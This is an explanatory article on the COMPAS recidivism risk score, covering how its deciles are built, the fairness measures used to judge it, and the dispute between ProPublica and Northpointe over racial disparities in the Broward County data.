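# The COMPAS recidivism score: the dispute over its fairness and the use of its data to test fair and explainable models

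## What COMPAS is and how a risk score is judged

COMPAS, short for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions, is commercial software that estimates how likely a person in the American criminal justice system is to reoffend. Jails, courts, and probation and parole agencies use it when deciding whom to release, how closely to supervise people and which services to offer them. Northpointe, now trading as equivant, first developed it in 1998. Its best-known output is a risk score from 1 to 10. Angwin, Larson and colleagues (2016) called the score biased against Black defendants in *Machine Bias*, an article for the news organisation ProPublica, and its fairness has been in dispute since. Their data on people arrested in Broward County, Florida, later became a standard test for methods intended to make fair or explainable predictions.

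Northpointe's founders, statistics professor Tim Brennan and prison manager Dave Wells, set out in 1989 to build a risk score for the corrections industry, according to *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (Chiodo, 2026), a set of Cambridge course notes that relies here on ProPublica's reporting. The score was supposed to help identify defendants suited to probation or treatment. Chiodo quotes Brennan as saying, "I wanted to stay away from the courts." But equivant's *Rigorous Decisions*, a page for prospective customers, now lists pretrial release and sentencing among the decisions that its tools support.

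Courts and corrections agencies use COMPAS at several stages. After an arrest, pretrial staff may produce a score for the judge who decides whether to release the defendant before trial. Before sentencing, the results may go into the judge's presentence report, a use covered by Michigan's *COMPAS at PSI Manual* (2017; PSI stands for presentence investigation). Probation departments use the scores to sort their caseloads, and New York State's Division of Probation and Correctional Alternatives described its own version as "primarily a supervision tool". A Northpointe brochure also lists uses in prisons and parole. Angwin and colleagues counted nine states in which judges received risk assessments at sentencing, but that count includes tools other than COMPAS.

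The Broward County sheriff's office began using COMPAS in May 2008. *Validation of the COMPAS Risk Assessment Classification Instrument*, a study by researchers at Florida State University, described the process two years later. Staff interviewed newly arrested people at the main jail and checked their criminal and driving records, which took about twenty minutes in all. The judge received the result at the first appearance hearing. Many people never got a score because they refused the interview, had a bond so low that they would soon pay it and leave, or were booked at one of three satellite jails that the pretrial staff could not cover.

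### From questionnaire to decile

About a third of the information in a COMPAS assessment comes from official records, a third from questions that the person answers alone and a third from a scripted interview. The software combines the answers to related questions into scales. The *Validation of the COMPAS Risk Assessment Classification Instrument* counts 22 of them in five categories: criminal involvement, relationships and lifestyle, personality and attitudes, family, and social exclusion. Most of these scales describe a person's needs, so that a case manager can plan around a drug problem or a lack of stable housing. Northpointe produces separate risk scales from the same interview. Its *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* (2012) says that the basic scales "are not meant to be predictive", while the risk scales combine selected items into a forecast.

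Many accounts miss the division between the questions that feed the risk score and those that assess needs. ProPublica described Northpointe's core product as "a set of scores derived from 137 questions", which is fair as a description of the whole assessment but easily leads a reader to think that every answer feeds the risk score. When a 2018 article in *Science Advances* wrote of 137 inputs, the company objected in equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances* that most of the questions concern needs and play no part in the prediction, and that the risk assessment has "six inputs only".

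In its 2016 reply to ProPublica, Northpointe listed seven inputs to the general recidivism scale, the one at the centre of the dispute: criminal involvement, drug problems, age at the time of the assessment, age at first adjudication (the first time a court ruled on an offence by the person), number of prior arrests, arrest rate, and a scale of vocational and educational problems. The *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* counts 25 questionnaire items in the same scale. This need not conflict with a list of six or seven inputs, since one input can be a scale of several items. The vocational and educational scale alone has eleven. Other differences are harder to reconcile. For example, the guide names criminal associates among the main factors, but the 2016 list leaves them out.

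None of these lists includes race, and the questionnaire does not ask about it. Average scores can still differ between racial groups, because arrest records and employment can differ on average between them.

The inputs become a score through a weighted sum. The guide prints the formula for a sister scale, which predicts violent offences, with the weights left as letters:

violent risk = − (w₁ × age) − (w₂ × age at first arrest) + (w₃ × history of violence) + (w₄ × vocational and educational problems) + (w₅ × history of noncompliance)

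Each weight reflects how strongly that item was associated with new violent offences in Northpointe's study data. The minus signs mean that age lowers the score, and the effect is large. Northpointe gives the example of a 51-year-old man with a long list of assault and weapons arrests, the first at 33, who falls in decile 3, a low score. If he were 25, with a first arrest at 16, he would be in decile 8. A young man with no violent record can also score medium or high. The guide describes the general scale as a linear equation too, but Northpointe has not published the weights for either scale, and a Wisconsin defendant challenged this secrecy in *State v. Loomis*. The company now also sells a revision, COMPAS-R, which it advertises in equivant's *Risk Needs Assessments* as shorter and "transparent", and scored by simply adding points.

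The weighted sum, or raw score, is hard to interpret on its own, so the software ranks the person against a reference population. Northpointe's composite norm group consists of 7,381 people drawn from prisons, jails, parole and probation across the country, whose raw scores on the general scale ran from −2.84 to 1.87. Northpointe sorted the group by raw score and divided it into ten parts of roughly equal size. A person's decile score is the number of the part into which their raw score falls. With the composite cut-points, a raw score of −0.10 lies between −0.20 and 0.00 and so gives decile 6. The deciles cover unequal ranges of raw scores. Decile 1 covers all scores up to −1.30, while decile 5 spans only 0.2 points, so a small change in the answers can move someone in the middle of the scale by a whole decile and leave someone at the bottom in the same one.

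Deciles 1 to 4 are labelled low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high, so about 60% of the reference population is medium or high. Northpointe's guide makes explicit that a decile is a rank, not a probability. A score of 8 does not mean an 80% chance of reoffending, and a judge cannot work out the chance from the score alone. If the reference group consisted of very violent people, a low decile for violence would not indicate a low risk. The choice of reference group therefore matters, and the customer makes it. To choose a group for future comparisons, Wisconsin's corrections department compared 17,593 assessments from one of its divisions and 3,546 from another with the national group in a draft paper, *Comparison of CORE Norm Groups*. The guide's default is a reference group of the same sex, but the version used in Broward was not calibrated separately for men and women.

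The labels also do not determine how defendants are treated. In 2010, Broward's pretrial office combined each defendant's three scores (for recidivism, violence and failure to appear in court). Everyone with a combined score of 1 to 5 received the lightest supervision, a visit every other month and a weekly phone call, even though Northpointe labels a 5 as medium. Scores of 8 to 10 led to a recommendation of electronic monitoring.

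The general scale is meant to predict a new misdemeanour or felony within two years of the assessment. In its *FAQ Document*, Northpointe describes this outcome as any arrest within two years and says it developed the scale on people awaiting sentence or entering probation. Broward uses it earlier, just after arrest. There is a separate pretrial scale, which Stanford Law School's *COMPAS PRRS II Factsheet* (2019) traces to a sample of 2,831 felony defendants in Kent County, Michigan. The Florida State researchers did their study partly because they found no published validation of COMPAS for predicting missed court dates or new arrests before trial.

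### Measuring a risk score

Researchers judge a risk score by comparing people's scores with their records after the two years have passed. The records reflect behaviour imperfectly, and this affects every measure described below. A person who commits a burglary but is never arrested is counted as not reoffending, while a person arrested for a burglary he had no part in may be counted as reoffending.

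Take 100 invented defendants, all with a score and two years of records.

| Score | Reoffended | Did not reoffend | All |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low (1–4) | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Medium (5–7) | 15 | 15 | 30 |
| High (8–10) | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| All | 40 | 60 | 100 |

The *base rate* is the share of the whole group that reoffended, here 40%. The other simple measures need a cutoff that turns each score into a yes or a no. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* groups medium and high scores as "higher risk" because Northpointe tells agencies in its guide to take more interest in those scores than in low ones. With that cutoff, 50 of the 100 defendants are higher risk and 50 are low risk.

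*Accuracy* is the share of labels that were correct. Here it is 70%, from the 40 people labeled low risk who did not reoffend and the 30 labeled higher risk who did. That figure means little without the base rate, since labeling every defendant low risk would be correct 60% of the time.

Accuracy also combines two kinds of mistake that harm different people in different ways. The *false positive rate* is the share of people who did not reoffend who had the higher-risk label, here 20 of 60, or 33%. A court might detain these people needlessly. The *false negative rate* is the share of people who did reoffend who had the low-risk label, here 10 of 40, or 25%. A court might release these people, and they would commit another crime.

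The *positive predictive value* is the share of people labelled higher risk who went on to reoffend. Here 30 of the 50 did, so the value is 60%. The other 20 are the false positives, who make up 33% of the 60 people who did not reoffend and 40% of the 50 who were labelled higher risk. A defendant who would not reoffend has reason to care about the first figure, which is his chance of getting the damaging label anyway. A judge who sees the label can use only the second kind of figure, because nobody knows at the hearing which defendants will not reoffend. Much of the dispute over COMPAS is about which of these two denominators is the right one.

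All of these numbers except the base rate depend on the cutoff score. Suppose that only high scores, 8 and up, count as higher risk. Then 5 of the 60 non-reoffenders are labeled higher risk, and the false positive rate drops from 33% to 8%. The positive predictive value rises to 75%, since 15 of the 20 people labeled higher risk reoffended. But 25 of the 40 reoffenders are not labeled higher risk, so the false negative rate rises from 25% to 63%. Accuracy is still 70%, with 15 correct predictions in the higher-risk group and 55 in the rest, so two courts could use the same tool with the same accuracy and make a very different mix of errors.

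The *AUC*, or "area under the curve", does not require choosing a cut. It is the chance that a randomly chosen person who reoffended has a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not, with a tie counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The invented table contains 40 × 60 = 2,400 pairs of one reoffender and one non-reoffender. Using only the three bands, the reoffender ranks higher in 1,425 pairs and the two tie in 700, so the AUC is (1,425 + 350) ÷ 2,400, or 0.74.

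In its guide, Northpointe rates an AUC of 0.65 to 0.69 as modest to moderate and 0.70 to 0.75 as moderate to strong. The guide's table of studies from Michigan, New York and California, with samples of 553 to 25,347 people, lists AUCs between 0.65 and 0.74. The invented tool would be at the top of that range, yet it labels a third of the people who never reoffend as higher risk. Northpointe tells practitioners that its scales identify groups of high-risk offenders and "not a particular high-risk individual", and that staff should expect to disagree with the computed score in about one case in ten and override it where they have grounds.

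If a score ranks people well, those with higher scores reoffend at higher rates. New York State's Division of Criminal Justice Services (DCJS) followed 16,303 people who had entered probation in 2009 and found that the rate of rearrest rose with each decile. A rising rate does not show whether the score is also *calibrated*, meaning that people with the same score reoffend at the same rate, whatever group they belong to. (Statisticians also use the word for a match between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies, but a decile has no predicted probability attached.) Suppose 12 of the 20 high scorers in the table come from the east of the county and 8 from the west. If 9 of the 12 and 6 of the 8 reoffended, the rate is 75% in both groups, so the score is calibrated in that band.

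The AUC would not detect poor calibration. If the software added one point to every easterner's score below 10, the ranking of easterners would barely change, and neither would the AUC within the east. But a 7 in the east would now mean what a 6 means in the west.

Calibration is one of several ways to compare groups. Each of the others requires a measure from the table to be equal for both groups. *Predictive parity* requires equal positive predictive values at a given cutoff. *Error rate balance*, which computer scientists often call equalized odds, requires equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates. *Statistical parity* requires only that the same share of each group receive the higher-risk label, so a researcher can check it without waiting to see who reoffends.

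## ProPublica's 2016 analysis of the Broward scores

Before ProPublica's analysis, Northpointe's 2009 validation study had found that COMPAS ranked white men slightly more accurately than Black men (69% against 67%), and the Florida State researchers had judged its accuracy in Broward "equivalent" across races. Angwin and colleagues noted that neither study had checked whether one group was more likely than another to get the wrong label. The reporters took their method from a small study of a different tool, the Level of Service Inventory-Revised. In 2006 Kevin Whiteacre of the Salvation Army had cross-tabulated scores and outcomes for 532 men in a work-release programme. He found that the tool wrongly classed 42.7% of the African Americans as high risk, compared with 27.7% of the white men.

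### From public records to a data file

ProPublica chose Broward because it is a large county that uses COMPAS for pretrial release, and because Florida has strong open-records laws. The sheriff's office responded to a public records request with the scores of all 18,610 people assessed in 2013 and 2014. The reporters dropped the scores from probation, parole and other stages, which left 11,757 people assessed before trial.

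The scores came without data on whether defendants reoffended, so the reporters downloaded about 80,000 criminal records, running up to 1 April 2016, from the county clerk's website. They matched these to the scores by first name, last name and date of birth. They added jail records from the sheriff and prison records from the state, and used the sheriff's classification of each person's race. Misspelt names and wrong birth dates produced some false matches. In a random sample of 400 cases, the reporters found 15 errors, a rate of 3.75% (plus or minus 1.8 percentage points).

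ProPublica also had to decide what counted as reoffending. Northpointe's 2009 study had defined it as a fingerprintable arrest with a charge and a filing. ProPublica interpreted this as an offence that led to a jail booking and took place after the crime for which the person was scored. It excluded traffic tickets, some municipal violations, arrests for missing a court date and later charges for older crimes. Driving with an expired licence counted because it is a misdemeanour, so the data class people booked for that as reoffenders along with people booked for armed robbery.

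The gap between recorded charges and actual crimes may also differ by race. *Predicting Crime*, a student notebook from Elements of Data Science that rebuilds ProPublica's tables from the released file, points out that where police patrol, whom they arrest and which cases prosecutors pursue probably all vary with race. If they do, the higher recorded rate among Black defendants may overstate the difference in behaviour.

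ProPublica's three main analyses use different numbers of people. For the error tables, it kept 7,214 people who had either reoffended within two years or spent at least two years out of custody. Barenstein found in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) that this rule included too many reoffenders but did not change the false positive rates. The regression also needed details of the original charge, so ProPublica dropped people whose arrest or charge it could not place within 30 days of the score, leaving 6,172. The survival model can include people with a shorter follow-up, so it covers 10,314. The database and code are public in ProPublica's *Data and analysis for 'Machine Bias'*, and several groups have reproduced its numbers.

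### Two kinds of error

With the cut at 5, ProPublica compared labels with outcomes separately for each race.

| Black defendants | Low (1–4) | Higher risk (5–10) | All |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Did not reoffend | 990 | 805 | 1,795 |
| Reoffended | 532 | 1,369 | 1,901 |
| All | 1,522 | 2,174 | 3,696 |

| White defendants | Low (1–4) | Higher risk (5–10) | All |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Did not reoffend | 1,139 | 349 | 1,488 |
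| Reoffended | 461 | 505 | 966 |
| All | 1,600 | 854 | 2,454 |

The false positive rate comes from the top row of each table. Of the 1,795 Black defendants who did not reoffend, 805 (44.9%) had the higher-risk label, compared with 349 of 1,488 white defendants (23.5%). The false negative rate comes from the second row. Of the 1,901 Black defendants who reoffended, 532 (28.0%) had a low score, compared with 461 of 966 white defendants (47.7%).

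A Black defendant with no new charge was nearly twice as likely as a white one to be labeled higher risk, and a white reoffender was 1.7 times as likely as a Black one to be labeled low risk. Both gaps persist in a smaller sample and at a higher cutoff. Responsibly's *Demo*, the documentation of a software library for fairness tests, gives the rates for the smaller sample of 6,172. False positive rates were 42.3% for Black defendants and 22.0% for white ones, and false negative rates were 28.5% and 49.6%, respectively. When ProPublica counted only scores of 8 and up as higher risk, the false positive rates fell to 16% for Black defendants and 5% for white ones, a larger ratio than before.

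Reading down the columns shows how often the higher-risk label was correct for each group. Of the 2,174 Black defendants with that label, 1,369 reoffended, a positive predictive value of 63%. For white defendants, it was 505 of 854, or 59%. By this measure, however, the label was wrong slightly more often for white defendants (41%) than for Black defendants (37%).

ProPublica itself mixed up the two denominators when it defended the article in July 2016. It wrote that 45% of Black "higher risk defendants were misclassified", against 23% of comparable white defendants. Those figures are the shares of non-reoffenders who were labeled higher risk. Among defendants labeled higher risk, 37% of Black defendants and 41% of white defendants did not reoffend, so the misclassification rate ProPublica described was higher for white defendants.

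A more interesting argument in the same reply is that the higher-risk label was too broad for Black defendants and too narrow for white defendants. COMPAS labeled 59% of Black defendants higher risk, although 51% reoffended, and 35% of white defendants, although 39% reoffended. This is true when scores of 5 and above count as higher risk, but it depends on the cutoff much more than the gap in error rates does. By the counts in Responsibly, a cutoff of 8 labels 27% of Black defendants and 11% of white defendants higher risk, well below the share of each group that reoffended.

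ProPublica also used the likelihood ratio, which it thought answered the objection that it had ignored base rates. This is the share of reoffenders who were labeled higher risk divided by the share of non-reoffenders who were given that label. It is 1.61 for Black defendants (72.0 ÷ 44.9) and 2.23 for white defendants (52.3 ÷ 23.5). ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* concluded from this that a white defendant labeled higher risk is more likely to reoffend than a Black defendant with that label.

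That does not follow, and their own tables contradict it. A likelihood ratio measures how much the label multiplies the odds of recidivism, so the final odds also depend on the starting odds. For Black defendants, the starting odds were 1,901 to 1,795, or 1.06, and multiplying by 1.61 gives 1.70, or a probability of 63%. For white defendants, they were 966 to 1,488, or 0.65, and multiplying by 2.23 gives 1.45, or a probability of 59%. The label is more informative about white defendants, but Black defendants with the label still have a higher recorded rate of recidivism.

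### What the 61 percent measures

The article's body text correctly reports that 61% of the people deemed likely to reoffend were arrested again within two years. This is the positive predictive value for all races together (2,035 of 3,317). A caption in the same article misstates the figure, describing the tool as one that "correctly predicts recidivism 61 percent of the time", and ProPublica's account of its methods makes the same mistake.

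Accuracy also counts the 2,681 people with low scores who did not reoffend, so the label was right for 2,681 + 2,035 = 4,716 of 7,214 people, or 65%. That is still not impressive, since calling everyone low risk would have been right for 55% of them. The label was right for 64% of Black defendants and 67% of white defendants.

The article's remark that the score was "somewhat more accurate than a coin flip" has a similar problem. If a coin flip decided who got the higher-risk label, about 45% of the people labeled would reoffend, because that is the base rate. The 61% should therefore be compared with 45%, not 50%.

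Chiodo (2026) still reports that the scores "correctly predicted recidivism 61% of the time" and calls this similar to Northpointe's claim of 68%. The two figures are not comparable, because Northpointe's is a measure of ranking, like the AUC.

### "45 percent more likely"

Black defendants in the file were younger or had longer records on average, one might suppose, and the score could be responding to that. ProPublica used a logistic regression to test the idea. The model describes the log of the odds that a person gets the higher-risk label as a sum. Leaving out the terms for other racial groups, ProPublica's estimate was:

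log odds = −1.526 + 0.477 (if Black) + 1.308 (if under 25) − 1.356 (if over 45) + 0.269 × (number of prior offences) + 0.221 (if female) − 0.311 (if the charge is a misdemeanour) + 0.686 (if the person reoffended within two years)

The coefficient of 0.477 means that, with everything else in the model equal, the odds for a Black defendant are e^0.477 = 1.61 times those for a white defendant. (That this matches the likelihood ratio above is a coincidence.) Odds are not probabilities, though, and 61% higher odds do not mean that the label is 61% more likely. Berkeley D-Lab's *Bias in the Data (Risk of Recidivism Analysis)*, a rerun of the analysis, sets out the conversion that leads to ProPublica's 45%:

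relative risk = odds ratio ÷ (1 − p₀ + p₀ × odds ratio)

Here p₀ is the probability for a white defendant at the model's baseline, where every other term is zero. The baseline defendant is a man between 25 and 45, charged with a felony, with no prior offences and no new offence in the next two years. His log odds are −1.526, which gives a probability of 0.18. For a Black man with the same characteristics, the log odds are −1.049, which gives a probability of 0.26. The ratio of the two probabilities is 1.45, which is where the figure "45 percent more likely" comes from.

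For anyone else the percentage is different, as the same equation shows.

| Man charged with a felony | White | Black | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Over 45, no priors, did not reoffend | 5% | 8% | 1.56 |
| 25 to 45, no priors, did not reoffend | 18% | 26% | 1.45 |
| Under 25, three priors, reoffended | 78% | 85% | 1.09 |

The article's statement that Black defendants were "45 percent more likely" to get a higher score is true of one kind of defendant and is not an average over the people in the file.

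In the sample of 6,172, among people with the same outcome, the odds of a higher-risk label were about 2.5 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones. Controlling for age, record, sex and type of charge lowers the ratio to 1.61, so these factors account for roughly half of the gap on the log scale that the model uses. Angwin and colleagues asked whether prior crimes, age and other such factors could explain the disparity and answered "No", which is stronger than these results support.

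The remaining difference is harder to interpret because COMPAS also uses drug problems, work and schooling, and age at first adjudication, which ProPublica's model omits. The model also groups age into three brackets, while the COMPAS formula uses the age itself. Some of the remaining difference may therefore come from omitted inputs that differ between the groups. This would not make the score fair, since one can object to counting unemployment against a defendant, but that objection would be different from one about race itself. Northpointe called the model misspecified. ProPublica maintained in its technical response that the model was only meant to detect a relationship between race and high scores that the other factors could not explain.

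Age had a far larger effect than race. A defendant under 25 was 2.5 times as likely as a middle-aged one to get a higher score, again at the baseline. The article opens with two defendants who differ in age by 23 years as well as in race. Brisha Borden, who is Black and was 18, took a child's bicycle and scored 8. Vernon Prater, who is white and was 41, stole tools from a shop and scored 3, although he had served five years for armed robbery. Both scores proved wrong, as Borden faced no new charge in two years and Prater went to prison for a later theft. But a formula that lowers the score with age would raise Borden's score relative to Prater's whatever their race.

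### Time to the next offence

In the error tables, someone who reoffends after a week counts the same as someone who reoffends after 23 months. To account for timing, ProPublica also fitted a Cox proportional hazards model, a standard method in medicine for comparing how quickly something happens in different groups. The hazard is the rate at which people who have not yet reoffended do so at a given moment, and the model estimates how many times higher it is in one group than in another.

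Each person entered the model on the day of the score and left it on the day of a new offence or on 1 April 2016. ProPublica excluded any time people spent incarcerated, so a person who went in and out of jail contributes several intervals, and the model has 13,344 rows for 10,314 people. *Fairness Is More Than Algorithms* (2025), a study of the same data, keeps only the first interval after release so that every defendant counts once.

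People in the high band reoffended at 3.5 times the rate of people in the low band, compared with 5.6 times in Northpointe's own study. The concordance, a counterpart of the AUC for survival data, was 63.6% with the three bands and 66.4% with the ten deciles. Northpointe had reported 68%. Concordance was almost the same for white defendants (62.5%) and Black defendants (62.3%). A score can evidently rank people about equally well within each group and still produce the uneven errors between groups shown in the tables.

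ProPublica then tested whether a high score meant the same increase in risk for both races. White defendants in the high band reoffended at 3.61 times the rate of those in the low band, while the ratio for Black defendants was 2.99. Berkeley D-Lab's *Bias in the algorithm* reproduces both figures. The p-value for the difference was 0.057, slightly above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance, but ProPublica concluded that the score "is performing differently among racial subgroups".

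The coefficients also show that the reoffending rate rises less from the low band to the high band for Black defendants because those with low scores start from a higher rate. Black defendants reoffended at 1.32 times the rate of white defendants in the low band and 1.09 times in the high band. ProPublica acknowledged that Black defendants had the higher rate in every band. Its technical response added that, after correcting for age, sex and prior crimes, Black defendants with higher scores were less risky than comparable white defendants. These findings can both be true because the first compares everyone with the same score, while the second compares people with similar records.

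The difference between the sexes was clearer. In the high band, 47.5% of women and 61.2% of men reoffended within two years. Broward did not use Northpointe's separate version of COMPAS for women.

ProPublica found that only 20% of the people the violence score labelled higher-risk went on to commit a violent crime, using the FBI's definition (murder, manslaughter, forcible rape, robbery and aggravated assault). The article called the score "remarkably unreliable". This result looks worse than those for the general score partly because violent reoffending was rare. Of the 6,454 people in the table, 736 reoffended violently, while 1,986 had the higher-risk label, so even a perfect ranking would have made the label right only 37% of the time. People with the label reoffended violently about two and a half times as often as people without it, and the concordance was 65.1%, close to that of the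 general score.

The violence scores showed the same racial pattern as before. The false positive rate was 38% for Black defendants and 18% for white defendants. The false negative rate was 38% for Black defendants and 63% for white defendants. In the regression, Black defendants with the baseline profile were 77% more likely than white defendants to get a higher violence score, though the probability for a white defendant with that profile was only about 0.10. In the survival model, however, ProPublica found no significant difference between the races in how strongly a high score predicted violent recidivism.

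### From unequal errors to "bias"

ProPublica's headline calls COMPAS "biased against blacks". The tables show unequal error rates, but inferring bias from them requires the premise that a fair score must be wrong equally often for black and white defendants who reoffend, and equally often for those who don't. Many people find this premise obvious, but Northpointe rejected it, and ProPublica never quite stated it.

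In August 2016 abegong (2016), a GitHub user who had reanalysed the data, asked Jeff Larson, one of the reporters, whether he meant that the score was statistically biased, with predictions that are systematically off for Black defendants, or unfair in some other sense. Larson replied that the user should look more closely at the published articles. ProPublica had come closest to an answer in its July reply, which quoted the statistician Andrew Gelman as saying that the score might be unbiased for the person passing sentence, but that "from the perspective of a criminal defendant it could be biased".

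The headline also describes software "used across the country", but the data come from one county and one stage of the criminal justice process. Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, objected that the report had not shown bias in COMPAS, let alone in risk assessment generally. They are right about risk assessment generally, since ProPublica tested no other tool.

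The article's best evidence that a COMPAS score changed a punishment comes from Wisconsin. After seeing the scores of Paul Zilly, who had stolen a lawnmower, a judge there threw out a plea deal of one year in county jail and gave him two years in prison. The judge later cut this to 18 months and said he would probably have given that sentence without COMPAS. However, ProPublica analysed errors in the scores from Broward, not Wisconsin, and Broward does not use COMPAS scores for sentencing.

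In Broward, a defendant's decile correlates only weakly with time spent in jail (about 0.21), and the reporters noted that people with high scores may stay longer because they are poorer and less able to pay bond. John Hurley, the judge who handled most of the release hearings, told ProPublica he had not relied on COMPAS in a couple of years. He had raised the bond for Borden and her friend from a recommended $0 to $1,000 each, but could not recall whether the scores had influenced him. The two spent two nights in jail.

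## Northpointe's reply: the same score means the same risk

Northpointe replied in July 2016 with a 37-page report that used ProPublica's data and reached the opposite conclusion. The company argued that an official deciding a case knows a defendant's risk label but not whether the defendant will reoffend, so the errors that matter are those among people with the same label. It said the error rates behind ProPublica's headline were of "no practical use to a practitioner in a criminal justice agency", a phrase that ProPublica quoted in its response.

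The higher-risk label was wrong for 37% of the Black defendants and 41% of the white defendants who received it. The low-risk label was wrong for 35% of the Black defendants and 29% of the white defendants who received it. Northpointe called the similarity of these rates predictive parity and took it as evidence that the label meant the same thing for both races.

The figures are close but not equal. In a two-proportion test on ProPublica's counts, the four-point gap in the higher-risk group is borderline significant (p ≈ 0.05), and the six-point gap in the low-risk group is too large to attribute to chance (p < 0.001). In both groups, Black defendants reoffended more often than white defendants with the same label. If the labels were off, they understated the recorded risk of Black defendants, which is the reverse of what ProPublica's headline suggests.

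Part of the gap comes from the width of the bands. White defendants' scores cluster at the bottom of the scale, while Black defendants' scores are spread evenly across it, so a Black defendant with a low score is more likely to have a 3 or 4 than a 1. Comparing defendants with the same decile score avoids this problem. *A computer program used for bail and sentencing decisions was labeled biased* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2016), a Washington Post article, reports that 60% of white defendants and 61% of Black defendants with a score of 7 reoffended. This similarity in reoffending rates at the same score, called calibration, supports Northpointe better than the company's own comparison of two broad groups.

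However, these are rates of recorded charges. If the records overstate offending more for Black defendants than for white defendants, a score that matches the records does too, and no analysis of this file could detect the difference in overstatement.

Northpointe's other main claim was "accuracy equity", by which it meant equal AUCs, and it reported an AUC of 0.69 for each race. ProPublica had not claimed that the score ranked defendants of one race less accurately, so this did not answer a charge it had made. ProPublica's own survival model had also found almost the same concordance for both races.

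### An outside test for bias

In September 2016, Flores and colleagues published a reanalysis in *Federal Probation* that supported Northpointe. The three researchers worked for a state university, a criminal justice institute and the federal courts' probation office. They said they were not advocating for COMPAS or for using risk scores at sentencing, but they favoured risk assessment elsewhere in corrections. They feared that a mistaken charge of bias would stall efforts to reduce imprisonment. Colleagues read the paper before publication, but it did not go through blind peer review.

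Their method comes from educational and psychological testing, where a test is biased if the same score predicts different results for different groups. They kept the 5,278 Black and white defendants from ProPublica's regression sample and first compared the AUCs, which were 0.70 for Black defendants and 0.69 for white defendants, not a significant difference. They then used logistic regression to predict rearrest from the decile score, age, sex and race. The regression would show bias if Black defendants were rearrested more or less often than white defendants at every score (a different intercept), or if each additional decile raised the risk more for one race than for the other (a different slope).

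In a model that adjusted only for age and sex, the odds of rearrest were 1.45 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. When the researchers added the decile score, the ratio fell to 1.09, which was not significantly different from 1. Each one-decile increase in the score multiplied the odds of rearrest by 1.30, and this multiplier was practically the same for both races.

The rates in each band are also close:

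| Share rearrested within two years | White | Black |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Low (1–4) | 29% | 35% |
| Medium (5–7) | 53% | 56% |
| High (8–10) | 73% | 75% |

The regression makes the match look slightly closer than it would to a judge who sees only the score. Older people reoffended less than younger people with the same score, and the Black defendants in the file are younger on average. Controlling for age therefore removes some of the racial difference that a comparison by score alone would show.

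The rates match less closely for violent offences. Among people with a high violence score, Black defendants were again more likely to have a new arrest for violence (47%, compared with 38% of white defendants). Flores and colleagues also found no significant effect of race here once the score was in the model, but a nine-point gap is hard to describe as the same risk.

Their criticisms of ProPublica vary in quality. They objected that the reporters had tested the recidivism scales on people awaiting trial, when the scales were meant for people on probation or parole, and called this "sufficient grounds to discredit their study". But Broward County was itself using the scales on people awaiting trial, so the mismatch is a reason to criticise the county. If the mismatch discredited ProPublica's study, it would also discredit their own, which used the same defendants. They also objected to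 merging three risk bands into two, but Northpointe's figures of 37% and 41% depend on the same merger.

They had a stronger case against ProPublica's claim that a high score meant a different increase in risk for each race. That result had just missed the usual threshold for significance, and they argued that a sample of more than 10,000 defendants called for a much stricter one, 0.001. The result therefore does not support ProPublica's conclusion, though it also does not prove that the increase is the same for both races.

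ProPublica's main regression compared the scores of people with the same outcome, while Flores and colleagues compared the outcomes of people with the same score. Flores and colleagues also thought that ProPublica's regression was backwards, because it used later offences to predict an earlier score, but the two regressions measure different things, as do the two ways of counting errors.

### ProPublica's answers

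ProPublica did not dispute Northpointe's central figures. In its July response, it wrote that about 60% of the people classed as higher risk later committed new crimes, and that the rate was the same for both races. Northpointe had called the unequal error rates "a natural consequence of using unbiased scoring rules" for groups whose scores are distributed differently. By ProPublica's summary, Northpointe was arguing that one would expect more Black defendants in the higher-risk group because they are arrested more often. ProPublica answered, "That is true, but not the whole story," and said the rest was how the errors affected defendants.

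To support this, it quoted Danielle Citron, a law professor at the University of Maryland, who objected to living with "a 40% inaccurate result, that is skewed against a subordinated group". She merges the two measures. The 40% is the error rate among people labeled higher risk, and that rate was slightly higher for white defendants.

Northpointe had complained about this kind of confusion. The table in ProPublica's article had a row for defendants "labeled higher risk, but didn't re-offend", with 23.5% for white defendants and 44.9% for African Americans. Many readers would take these as shares of the people with the label. In Northpointe's terms, ProPublica had presented "model errors", which are shares of people with a known outcome, as "target population errors", which are shares of people with a given label. ProPublica answered "Not so" and said it had reported true and false positive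 rates. The numbers were correct, but Northpointe was right about the wording, and ProPublica had made the same mistake in its own defence.

Northpointe also argued that counting medium scores as higher risk inflated the false positive rate. That is true for both races. ProPublica replied that the disparity was "starker" when only high scores counted. Flores and colleagues calculated the rates at both cutoffs, and each side can find support in them:

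| | White | Black |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Scores of 5 and up count as higher risk** | | |
| Labelled people who reoffended | 59% | 65% |
| Non-reoffenders with the label | 22% | 42% |
| **Scores of 8 and up count as higher risk** | | |
| Labelled people who reoffended | 73% | 75% |
| Non-reoffenders with the label | 5% | 14% |

At the stricter cutoff, the ratio between the false positive rates rises from about two to about three, but the difference shrinks from 20 percentage points to 9, so whether the disparity grows depends on which measure is used. The gap on Northpointe's measure nearly closes. Changing the cutoff therefore resolves neither ProPublica's objection to COMPAS nor Northpointe's objection to ProPublica's analysis.

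Northpointe also complained that ProPublica had not told readers that the comparison of true and false positive rates was "inconclusive". COMPAS labelled 72% of Black reoffenders as higher risk, but only 52% of white reoffenders. Black defendants who did not reoffend were also more likely to be wrongly labelled, so neither group had the better predictions on both measures. ProPublica answered that this was irrelevant to its question of whether higher scores were distributed unequally.

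Northpointe also published nearly identical receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curves for Black and white defendants. An ROC curve plots the share of reoffenders labeled higher risk against the share of non-reoffenders labeled higher risk at every possible cutoff, and the AUC is the area under it. ProPublica objected that Northpointe had smoothed the curves, which is suitable for a continuous measure but hides differences when there are only ten possible scores. Identical curves would not have refuted ProPublica's main finding, because the same cutoff can fall at different points on the same curve. It falls further along for Black defendants, where the tool catches more reoffenders and mislabels more non-reoffenders.

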